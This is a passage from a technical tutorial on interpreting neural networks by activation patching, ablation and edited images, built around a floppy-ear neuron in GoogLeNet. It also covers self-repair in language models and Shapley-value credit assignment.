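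4. Run the floppy-ear image again, with the neuron patched to its values from the pointed-ear image.

Let $L(e, a)$ be the dog-cat log-odds when the image has ears $e$ and the neuron has activation $a$. The ears are either floppy ($F$) or pointed ($P$), and $a_F$ and $a_P$ are the neuron's own activations on the two images. The total effect of ear shape is

$$\text{total} = L(F, a_F) - L(P, a_P)$$

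The effect through the neuron is the change when the image keeps its pointed ears and only the neuron takes its floppy-ear value:

$$\text{through the neuron} = L(P, a_F) - L(P, a_P)$$

The remaining effect is the change when the neuron already has its floppy-ear value and the ears in the image change:

$$\text{remaining} = L(F, a_F) - L(P, a_F)$$

The last two add up to the total because $L(P, a_F)$ cancels. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (2024) uses the same split for neurons.

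This is a form of mediation analysis. The neuron is the mediator, the effect of ear shape through it is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of interpretability research, credits these ideas to Robins and Greenland (1992) and Pearl (2001). It also describes the indirect effect more loosely, as the change in the output when a researcher intervenes on a component. Zero ablation fits that looser description, but it measures the effect of ear shape through the neuron only if the neuron outputs zero on the pointed-ear image.

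"Direct" can be misleading here because the remaining effect includes every other route through the network. If ear shape affects the decision mostly through GoogLeNet's other floppy-ear neurons, their contribution counts as direct.

Outside neural networks, researchers often cannot set a mediator to a chosen value, so they fit a statistical model and estimate the effects from it. In a network, all four combinations of ears and activation can simply be run. Here are invented results for one pair:

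| Log-odds | Neuron at its pointed-ear value | Neuron at its floppy-ear value |
|---|---|---|
| Image with pointed ears | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Image with floppy ears | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The total effect of ear shape on the log-odds is 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0. Putting the floppy-ear activation into the pointed-ear run raises the log-odds from 1.0 to 1.4, so changing the neuron alone restores 0.4 of the effect and leaves 1.6. Putting the pointed-ear activation into the floppy-ear run lowers the log-odds from 3.0 to 2.8, which removes only 0.2 of the effect and leaves 1.8.

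### Why the two figures differ

The two patches give different figures because the neuron's effect on the log-odds depends on what the other routes contribute. If their contributions just added together, the figures would be the same.

A limit on the total ear signal could produce these numbers. Suppose that the neuron contributes 0.4 to a signal $s$, that other floppy-ear neurons contribute 1.8, and that a later step subtracts $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)$, so the signal can add at most 2.0 to the log-odds. In the pointed-ear run, the patched neuron is the only source of the signal, so it adds its full 0.4. In the floppy-ear run, the contributions total 2.2, which the later step cuts to 2.0. Removing the neuron leaves 1.8, so the log-odds fall by only 0.2.

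The gap can be much wider when a later step passes on only the larger of two equal ear signals. Patching either neuron into the pointed-ear run then restores the whole effect, while removing either one from the floppy-ear run changes nothing. When a later neuron responds only if it receives both signals, as in the ear-and-snout example, patching in either neuron alone restores nothing, and removing either one eliminates the whole effect.

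The researcher should therefore report both figures, 20% and 10%. Neither is the share of the network's information about ears that the neuron holds, and the shares for several neurons don't have to add up to 100%.

### What to copy and which pairs to keep

Copying all 528 mixed4d channels from the floppy-ear image into the pointed-ear run can catch mistakes in the code. The result must be exactly 3.0, because GoogLeNet has no connections that bypass mixed4d. If it isn't, the code is editing the wrong layer or the wrong images.

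The animal must also be in the same place in both images. Patching copies the neuron's values position by position, so if the head is in a different place, the copied ear signal won't line up with it.

It might seem enough to patch only the positions over the ears, but this can miss part of the effect. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested a similar patch in image classifiers. They compared images with and without a visual cue, such as the water behind a bird. At each layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's own positions with those from the image without the cue, and measured how much of the cue's effect this undid:

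$$W = \frac{z_c(\text{with cue}) - z_c(\text{patched})}{z_c(\text{with cue}) - z_c(\text{without cue})}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of the class the network predicts for the original image. A score of 1 means the patch undid the whole effect, and 0 means it undid none. Applying the same formula to the log-odds in the example, with one channel patched, gives (3.0 − 2.8)/(3.0 − 1.0) = 0.1. Wang and Lu patched every channel at the cue's positions, and only in the image with the cue, so their results do not show what any single neuron contributes.

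In 86% to 93% of the pairs, depending on the dataset and network, the score fell below a threshold at some depth and stayed there for several layers. After that, replacing the activations at the cue's original position barely changed the prediction, although the cue still affected it. In ResNet-50 this typically happened 61% to 66% of the way through the network, and Mixed4d is at a similar depth in GoogLeNet, about two-thirds of the way through. Ears are much smaller than the backgrounds in that study, and the network is different, but the result is a good reason to patch the neuron at all positions first, then only at the ears to see how much of the effect remains.

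Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the logit by at least a set amount. This avoids dividing by a number close to zero, but it could discard informative pairs. If floppy ears add 0.5 to the log-odds through one neuron and subtract 0.5 through others, the total effect is zero even though the neuron matters. It is safer to keep every valid pair, average the effect through the neuron and the total effect separately, and divide only at the end, if at all.

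### What edited images have shown

Most published image-editing studies of classifiers measure the total effect of an edit and do not trace it through a neuron. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) changed one part of a scene at a time. For example, they used a segmentation network to find the grass in a photograph and a second method to repaint it in a different texture. Repainting the grass in ImageNet photographs lowered a VGG16 classifier's accuracy by 25% on "croquet ball" but did not change it on "collie".

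The effect also depended on the new texture. Making plants look floral hurt accuracy on "damselfly" by 15% more than making them look snowy. Likewise, in a test of ear shape, replacing floppy ears with upright ones might have a different effect from replacing them with folded ones. Repainting leaves an object's outline largely intact, so it suits a test of ear fur better than one of ear shape.

In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2026) trained the same kind of convolutional network on three sets of dog and cat photographs: one unbiased, one with only dark cats and light dogs, and one with only dark dogs and light cats. They then used an image-editing model to gradually darken the fur of a light-furred dog and, separately, the background.

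Their score is the average size of the change in the classifier's output per step:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\nabla_x F(I_{x_i})\big|$$

Here $I_{x_i}$ is the image at step $i$, $F$ is the classifier's output, and the gradient is its rate of change as the edit $x$ gets stronger. A score of 0.01 means that the output changed by one percentage point per step on average. For the light-furred dog, the results were:

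| Classifier trained on | Fur colour score | Prediction changed? | Background score | Prediction changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased photographs | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 | No |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 | No |
| Dark dogs, light cats | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 | No |

Fur colour affected all three classifiers far more than the background did, and it changed the answer of both biased ones. But the unbiased classifier's score was only about 10% lower than theirs, so the score on a single photograph barely distinguishes biased classifiers from unbiased ones. The average score over all the test photographs of dark cats separates them better, at 0.0015 for the unbiased classifier and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones.

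Penzel and Denzler also compared each score with those from 10,000 random reorderings of the outputs. All six results in the table were significant at the 1% level, even the background score of 0.00006.

Editing an image gradually can reveal effects that comparing two images would not. Penzel and Denzler describe a young person whose hair turns from brown to grey to white. An age classifier might guess a higher age for grey hair, then a lower one for white, since some young people dye their hair platinum blonde. Comparing only brown with white would show almost no effect. A researcher could similarly make the ears droop a little further in each image and record the neuron's activation and the log-odds at every step. If the log-odds change most over steps where the neuron's activation stays flat, the neuron cannot be responsible for that change.

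In a 2025 preprint, Penzel and Denzler argue for editing images rather than activations. Neurons often respond to several things, and nobody can look at an edited activation to see what else has changed. Testing a claim about a neuron still requires intervening inside the network, but patching between matched images reduces this problem. Patching gives the neuron a value it had on another image of the same animal, and anyone can inspect the two images.

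### Editing an image to change a neuron

In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) started with a neuron instead of a visual property such as ear shape. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn a real photograph into a similar, realistic image that raised or lowered the activation of one neuron in the last layer of a ResNet-50. They penalized changes to the main object because they were looking for neurons that respond to the background.

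Raising the activation of a neuron linked to the class "fiddler crab" added sand to the photograph, and lowering it removed the sand. Changing a neuron linked to "prairie chicken" had the same effect on dry grass. The classifier's confidence in the class changed greatly, even though the animals hardly changed.

Augustin and colleagues also measured how much of the activation in the edited images came from outside the main object. It was 77% to 86% for four neurons that earlier work had labelled as background detectors, and 31% to 50% for four labelled as object detectors. They note that these figures are biased towards the background, because the penalty pushed changes away from the object even when the neuron responded to it.

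The fiddler crab experiment is good evidence that sand excites the neuron and that adding sand affects the class. It does not establish that the sand affects the class through that neuron, because sand may also change many of the layer's other 2,047 neurons. To find out, a researcher could run the sandy image with the neuron held at its value from the image without sand. For this layer, the answer takes only one multiplication. Each logit is a weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a constant, so the effect of the sand through the neuron is

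$$\Delta z_c = w_c\,(a_{\text{sand}} - a_{\text{no sand}})$$

where $w_c$ is the neuron's weight for class $c$. Patching in either direction gives the same figure for a logit, because nothing nonlinear lies in between. For a neuron in mixed4d, the researcher needs all four runs.

To apply this method to ears, the penalty would have to discourage changes to everything except the ears. The resulting images would still be better for finding out what the neuron detects than for measuring how much ears matter. The optimisation searches for changes that alter the neuron's activation, and these may be larger or stranger than the difference between a Labrador's ears and a husky's. For the paired test, the researcher should make the edits without using the classifier.

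In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) also turned changes in a neuron into changes in an image. They trained a simple linear model to translate the activations of ResNet-50's second-to-last layer into the inputs of an image generator. They could then raise or lower one of that layer's 2,048 neurons, generate the corresponding picture of a dog and run it through the classifier.

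Some neurons mainly changed one part of the dog, such as the length of its ears or legs. In many others, changes to the ears, snout and head overlapped. For several breeds, some neurons changed the probability of the correct breed by more than 0.15 on average, but no neuron did for the Border Collie. These probabilities come from classifying the new pictures, so they reflect every change in each picture, not just one neuron's signal. So far the method works only on generated images, and its linear model may itself link longer ears to longer snouts if the two occur together in its training pictures.

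### Edits that change more than the ears

An image-editing model instructed to give a Labrador pointed ears may also give it a husky's muzzle, because the two often occur together in photographs. The total effect would then include the effect of the muzzle. Patching doesn't solve this, because if the neuron responds to muzzles as well as ears, the patch copies both responses and the researcher attributes both to the ears.

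Some other changes are unavoidable, since a drooping ear hides part of the cheek and casts a shadow. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) distinguishes image edits that change only one attribute from edits that also let dependent attributes change. Its mediators are image attributes, such as brightness, not neurons. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) found that edits that let dependent attributes change usually matched the requested change better but were more likely to lose the identity of the original. For the ear test, it is reasonable to count the hidden cheek and the shadow as part of ear shape, but not a new muzzle or coat.

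The most direct check is to measure the edited images. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) did this for handwritten digits, where thickness, slant and brightness are easy to calculate. It compared each attribute's requested value with the value measured in the edited image, and found that the two agreed on average, with some scatter. It also checked that changing which digit an image showed did not change the other attributes.

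Dogs are harder to measure, but Wehrheim and colleagues trained a segmentation model on a few labelled images to mark parts such as the ears, snout and eyes, then calculated each part's area, brightness, smoothness, elongation and angle. In one series of images that turned a pug into a Chihuahua, the area of the ears grew steadily. In a valid ear pair, the ears' measurements should change while those of the snout, eyes and body stay nearly the same, except where the ears cover them.

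Someone still has to check the pairs. Penzel and Denzler report failed edits even though they used a model built to follow editing instructions. When Augustin and colleagues tried to turn one photograph into a "Clumber", a breed of spaniel, the image generator did not associate the word with a dog and produced a person. An edited image can also come back at a different resolution, as LINE's object removals showed. Whoever rejects bad pairs should not see the classifier's outputs, because they may otherwise be stricter with pairs that give unwelcome results.

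Pasting only the edited ears back into the original photograph prevents stray changes outside the pasted region, although the seam may affect the classifier. Pasting fails if the editing model has moved the head or changed the lighting.

A sham edit measures the effect of the editing itself. The researcher asks the editing model to replace the dog's floppy ears with other floppy ears of the same shape, then runs the edited image through the classifier. If the log-odds fall by 0.3, edits of this kind can shift the log-odds by about that much without any change in ear shape.

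Editing in both directions helps cancel such a shift. Suppose the true effect of ear shape is 2.0, and any edit lowers the log-odds by 0.3. Giving pointed ears to a floppy-eared dog at 3.0 brings it to 0.7, an apparent effect of 2.3. Giving floppy ears to a pointed-eared dog at 1.0 brings it to 2.7, an apparent effect of 1.7. The average is the correct 2.0, and the gap of 0.6 is twice the shift from editing. This works only if editing shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both directions. It does not help if the editing model always adds a husky's muzzle with pointed ears and a Labrador's with floppy ones, because that error changes the apparent effect the same way in both directions. Only the measurements of the other parts, or rendered heads on which the researcher controls every part, would expose it.

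## Why an ablation can show too little or too much

An ablation measures how much a neuron adds while the rest of the network keeps working, which may differ greatly from its share of the decision. The measured effect is too small if other neurons carry the same signal or later layers compensate for the loss. It is too large if several neurons depend on one another or the replacement value disrupts later layers.

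### Two ear neurons

Suppose two floppy-ear neurons, $a$ and $b$, both output 4 on a photograph of a spaniel. If the next layer computes $\min(4, a+b)$, either neuron alone is enough for the full output of 4, but if it computes $\min(a, b)$, both are necessary.

| | $\min(4, a+b)$ | $\min(a, b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both active | 4 | 4 |
| Output with $a$ silenced | 4 | 0 |
| Output with $b$ silenced | 4 | 0 |
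| Output with both silenced | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the two single effects | 0 | 8 |
| Effect of silencing both | 4 | 4 |

A researcher who silenced only one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters in the first case. In the second case, each neuron would seem to account for the whole output, so their individual effects would add up to twice the output. ReLUs can compute both functions, since $\min(4,a+b) = a+b-\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-4)$ and $\min(a,b) = a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$.

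The check is to silence both neurons together. If $\Delta$ is the fall in the output, the interaction between the two neurons is

$$I_{ab} = \Delta_{ab} - \Delta_a - \Delta_b$$

The interaction is +4 in the first case, which means the neurons are redundant, and −4 in the second, which means each depends on the other. An interaction of zero means their effects add up. Meyes and colleagues found interactions of this kind between neurons in their small digit-classification network.

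Redundancy can depend on the photograph. If the ears are partly hidden and each neuron outputs only 1.5, then $\min(4, a+b)$ is 3, and silencing either neuron removes 1.5. The two neurons are redundant on clear photographs and additive on those where the ears are partly hidden. An average over all photographs would mix the two cases, so a neuron's effect should be plotted against the total activity of all the floppy-ear neurons.

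### Later layers that make up for a loss

A redundant neuron does the same thing whether or not the first neuron is working, while a compensating neuron changes its activation when the first is silenced. Suppose the first neuron has activation $a$, a later neuron computes $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(3-a)$, and the network adds $a$ and $b$. With $a = 4$, $b$ is 0 and the total is 4. Silencing the first neuron raises $b$ to 3, so the total falls by only 1. If the researcher also holds $b$ at its original value of 0, the total falls by 4. Holding the second neuron fixed reveals compensation but not redundancy, because a redundant neuron's activation would not have changed anyway.

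In GoogLeNet, the other floppy-ear neurons in mixed4d cannot compensate in this way, because channels in the same layer do not feed into one another. Silencing one leaves the other 527 unchanged, so any compensation has to come from the three modules above.

Researchers who study language models call this self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), ablating one attention layer made a later one affect the answer more, while the other attention layers barely changed. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so training with missing parts does not explain it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that self-repair also occurs on ordinary text when a single attention head is ablated, but that it is incomplete and noisy.

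Two papers from 2026 disagree about what happens in these cases. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for backups by removing the main components first. Their main test uses GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John, where three attention heads contribute most to the right name. Removing all three lowers the logit gap between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined contribution of eight previously identified backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

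The group ablates every other head twice, once with the main heads $S$ in place and once without them, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows:

$$\text{growth}_u = E\big(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - E\big(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here $z_M$ is the model's logits after removing the set $M$, and $E$ measures the size of a change in the logits, with more weight on words the model considers likely. In the two-neuron example, if we use the output itself instead of $E$, silencing $b$ has an effect of 0 while $a$ is active and 4 once $a$ is silenced. The effect grows by 4, which equals the interaction. For $\min(a,b)$, the growth is −4.

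This ranking placed a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues then drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. When they removed these sets instead of the main heads, the ranking placed a true backup higher only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The result therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

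Finally, they removed the main heads and held the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs. The logit gap fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, a figure with a wide margin of error. This is good evidence that the top-ranked heads compensate for the removed ones. The method is less informative elsewhere, as the rank correlation between a head's growth and the repair it carried out averaged only 0.12 across twelve tests on four mechanisms.

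Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some later components, which they call counterweights, always work against the main one in proportion to its signal. Removing the main component also removes the signal the counterweights respond to, so their opposition disappears and part of the damage seems to repair itself. They argue that this happens without any backup switching on.

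They tested four language models on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues moved these core neurons in steps between their value $a$ on one statement and their value $a'$ on a matching statement with the opposite answer. A replacement value $v$ corresponds to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

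A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between the two values, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. At each dose, they measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. A backup that switched on only after a loss would stay flat at first and then rise, instead of following a straight line. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at doses in between fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John sentences, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

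On both accounts, ablating the main component alone understates its importance. The accounts differ on whether the other components were already responding to it before the ablation. The experiment by Gong and colleagues can't settle this, because holding a counterweight at its original output would also reveal extra damage. The evidence for counterweights is also limited. It comes mainly from one task, the components studied had outputs that could be read as words for truth or falsehood, and three of the ten GPT-2 heads did not fit.

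The straight-line test would be hard to interpret in GoogLeNet because its neurons use ReLU. For example, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(3-a)$ receives $a$ through a fixed negative weight, as a counterweight would. But it stays at 0 until $a$ drops below 3 and then rises, so its curve would look like a backup switching on.

Ablation and patching can also give different results for a neuron when no other part of the network compensates. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that, in a simple additive model, patching a component changes the output by the difference between its values on two inputs, while ablating it changes the output by its value on one. Suppose the dog-cat log-odds are $a + b - 4$, where $a$ and $b$ are the outputs of two ear neurons, and both neurons output 5 for floppy ears and 1 for pointed ears.

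| Image and intervention | Log-odds | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Floppy ears | 5 + 5 − 4 = 6 | Dog |
| Floppy ears, one neuron zeroed | 0 + 5 − 4 = 1 | Dog |
| Pointed ears | 1 + 1 − 4 = −2 | Cat |
| Pointed ears, one neuron zeroed | 0 + 1 − 4 = −3 | Cat |
| Pointed ears, one neuron patched from the floppy-ear image | 5 + 1 − 4 = 2 | Dog |

Patching either neuron changes the answer, but zeroing either one does not. A researcher who counted only changed answers might suspect self-repair, even though the two neurons' effects simply add up.

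### Joint removal in image classifiers

Neither of the two papers on self-repair tested an image classifier. The closest equivalent is *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026). MambaVision is an ImageNet classifier that combines attention layers with Mamba layers, which process the patches of an image in sequence. Kousar and Zia replaced the outputs of whole layers, rather than single neurons, with their averages and measured accuracy on all 50,000 validation photographs.

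In the smallest MambaVision, the accuracy losses from removing each of the six attention layers separately added up to 3.0 percentage points. Removing all six together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times as much. Removing all six Mamba layers together lowered it by 3.9 points, 3.7 times the sum of their separate losses. Across three sizes of the network, the ratio of the joint loss to the sum of the separate losses ranged from 3.7 to 8.4.

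Disturbing several layers at once might do extra damage regardless of what the layers compute. To test this, Kousar and Zia took the change that ablation makes to each layer's output and shuffled it among the channels. A shuffled change is as large as the real one and enters at the same place, but is unrelated to what the layer computed. They used the same shuffle for neighbouring layers so that changes that reinforced each other before shuffling would still reinforce each other. Shuffled changes to all six attention layers caused a 7.8-point drop, far less than the 20.6-point drop from ablating those layers together, so most of the joint damage came from losing what the layers compute.

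Among pairs of layers, by contrast, only one of the four with the strongest interactions did clearly more joint damage than shuffled changes did. A positive interaction between two floppy-ear neurons is therefore weak evidence of redundancy until the researcher compares it with interactions within matched pairs of other neurons. Kousar and Zia describe their group results as compensation, but they did not hold the remaining layers at their original outputs, so redundancy could also explain the results.

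A classifier can still recognise some images of a class after losing the channels that seem to explain it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) searched a small classifier for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 to find, for each class, a small set of channels that could recognise it on their own, then removed that set from the full network. Accuracy on dogs fell from 53.4% to 0.1%, but accuracy on birds fell only from 82.1% to 28.0%. The network evidently had another way to recognise some birds, even though the bird channels alone had scored 100%. That score counts only photographs of birds, so channels that labelled every image "bird" would also get it.

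### When the replacement does the damage

An ablation can also change the dog and cat scores for reasons unrelated to ears. Suppose a floppy-ear neuron outputs 4 on floppy-eared dogs and 2 on pointed-eared ones, and a head neuron outputs 4 on both. A later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{head} - \text{ear} - 2)$, which is 0 on both kinds of dog, and adds its output to the tiger cat logit. Zeroing the ear neuron raises the later neuron's output to 2, so the tiger cat logit goes up by 2, although changing the ears from floppy to pointed would not have affected that logit.

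*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, which makes the results misleading.

Smaller doses help expose the problem. In the example, lowering the ear neuron from 4 to 3 and then to 2 changes nothing. The tiger cat logit rises only below 2, a range the neuron never reaches in the dog photographs. On the scale used by Ahmad and colleagues, zeroing is a dose of −3, although −1 is enough to give the neuron its pointed-ear value. The overdose can be much larger. Zeroing a neuron that outputs 4.0 with floppy ears and 3.8 with pointed ears is a dose of −39.

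Another check is to compare the ablation with an equally large change that carries no information about the neuron. Kousar and Zia did this for whole layers by shuffling the changes. In the smallest MambaVision, removing one layer lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, more than removing any other, but shuffled changes to the same layer lowered it by 1.29 points. This layer would rank as the most important by ablation, although the network may just be sensitive to any disturbance there.

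They repeated the test on two classifiers without Mamba layers, Swin-T and DeiT-Small:

| Network | Average accuracy lost per layer (points) | Largest gap between real and shuffled damage (points) | Typical gap relative to typical damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision, smallest | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 8.75 | 0.91 |

In the last column, 0 would mean that shuffled changes fully reproduce the damage, and 1 would mean that the gap is as large as the damage itself. DeiT-Small was the only model in which the damage depended mostly on what the ablation removed. A shuffled change can also be more abnormal than the real ablation. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled change did 10.1 points of damage, against 1.4 for the real ablation, probably because shuffling moved large values into channels that are normally small. A single shuffle can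 also give a misleading estimate. In Swin-T's first layer, the real ablation appeared to do 1.65 points more damage when compared with one shuffle, but the average difference over ten shuffles was 0.32 points.

A change to a single neuron involves only one channel, so it can't be shuffled among channels. The nearest equivalent is to subtract the same amounts, at the same positions, from other mixed4d channels that are active enough there. This is a stricter matched control because it matches the size of the change as well as the neurons' usual activity.

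Comparing with unrelated classes helps separate an ear-specific effect from general damage. If a Labrador's lead over the tiger cat drops from 5 to 4 and its lead over "sports car" from 10 to 8, both leads have shrunk by a fifth, which suggests that the network has simply become less confident. By contrast, Kousar and Zia found that some interventions raised the average probability of the correct class while lowering accuracy.

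A dog neuron may also carry a car signal, so a change in the scores of unrelated classes isn't always a sign of disruption. If the neuron does carry a car signal, the car scores should change even when its activation is changed only slightly. In the example above, disruption began only once the activation left its normal range.

### Sharing credit with Shapley values

One principled way to divide the credit between interacting neurons is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide the winnings of a team among its players. Let $V(S)$ be the network's performance when only the neurons in set $S$ are working, and $N$ the set of all neurons. The Shapley value of neuron $i$ is

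$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}}$$

This is the same as switching the neurons on one at a time, recording how much performance rises when neuron $i$ joins, and averaging over every possible order. With two neurons there are only two orders:

$$\phi_a = \tfrac12\big[V(\{a\}) - V(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[V(\{a,b\}) - V(\{b\})\big]$$

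For $\min(4, a+b)$, this gives ½(4 − 0) + ½(4 − 4) = 2. For $\min(a,b)$, it gives ½(0 − 0) + ½(4 − 0) = 2. Each neuron gets half of the output of 4 in both cases. Because the Shapley value is the same whether either neuron is enough alone or both are required, the researcher should report the interaction as well.

*Neuron Shapley* shows that this is the only division of the total that satisfies three conditions. A neuron that never changes performance gets nothing, two interchangeable neurons get equal shares, and if performance is the sum of two measures, each neuron's share is the sum of its shares for those measures.

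Computing exact values for all of Inception-v3's filters would require testing every possible set of them. The paper instead samples random orders of the filters and concentrates on those that might rank in the top 100. Removing the 20 highest-ranked filters lowered the network's accuracy from 74% to 8%, and removing 30 lowered it to chance.

The method also works for single classes. For "carousel", removing the 10 most important class-specific filters cut accuracy on that class to 20%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. When the filters were instead ranked by neuron conductance, which is based on gradients, removing the top 10 and 20 cut accuracy to 64% and 40%. In the four classes shown, the Shapley ranking also found more damaging sets than a ranking by single ablations, as expected if some filters are redundant. One of the most important filters for "dumbbell" responded to people with visible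 arms, probably because such people often appear in photographs with dumbbells.

Shapley values can be negative. In a network that classified gender from faces, removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9% and lowered accuracy on the original test set only slightly.

These results show that the ranking finds filters whose joint removal does great damage, but they don't show that each value is the filter's true share of the credit. Many of the filter sets in the average leave out most of the network, so it barely works. The sampling method saves time by treating a filter added to such a network as contributing nothing.

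Both problems shrink if the researcher divides the credit only among the floppy-ear neurons and leaves everything else intact. Four such neurons form only 16 sets, so the researcher can easily compute each neuron's exact share, using the dog-cat log-odds as $V$. The shares add up to the difference in log-odds between keeping all four neurons and ablating all four.

### More than one group can flip the answer

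How special a group of neurons looks in an ablation depends on how close the decision was. Suppose a classifier favours "dog" over "cat" by 1.0 in log-odds, and six ear neurons each contribute 0.6. Silencing any two of them flips the answer, so 15 different pairs would work, and the six neurons can be split into three separate pairs that each do so. A researcher who found one pair and stopped could easily believe it was the mechanism behind the decision. If the lead were 3.2, flipping the answer would take all six neurons.

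Yavuz measured this in language models with the two-step questions. In the one about *The Lion King*, the first step leads to Simba, and the right answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This usually made the model prefer the first-step answer, while patching 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

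The full group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in a third. Many questions had two non-overlapping subsets that each flipped the answer. Among the questions that the full group could flip, this was true of three out of ten in Qwen3-1.7B, seven out of ten in Llama-3.2-1B and seven out of eight in Gemma-3-1B.

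Separate subsets were more common when the right answer had a smaller lead. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a lead of less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose this dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. The search also covered only subsets drawn from 12 selected neurons, so it could have missed alternatives elsewhere in the model.

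*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that large models have so many possible sets of connections that we should expect quite different sets to produce nearly the same output by coincidence. If the score for the model's answer is above the next-highest score by more than the difference between those outputs, the sets give the same answer.

In image classifiers, the group a researcher finds can also depend on the photographs used to search for it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, reduce this problem for ImageNet classifiers and a language model. They delete each photograph of a class at random with probability $p$, rerun the search, and repeat this many times. They keep a neuron only if more than a share $\tau$ of the searches select it. With high statistical confidence, this choice would stay the same after any

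$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or replacements of photographs. With $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.9$, for example, $r$ is 4. For "African crocodile", the procedure kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds. On photographs unlike those used in the search, the stable groups were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons.

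Even if a search finds the same group of neurons every time, other groups might also flip the answer. To look for them, the researcher can exclude the neurons already found and search again. If a second group of floppy-ear channels also flips the answer, the first is not the only group that can change the decision.
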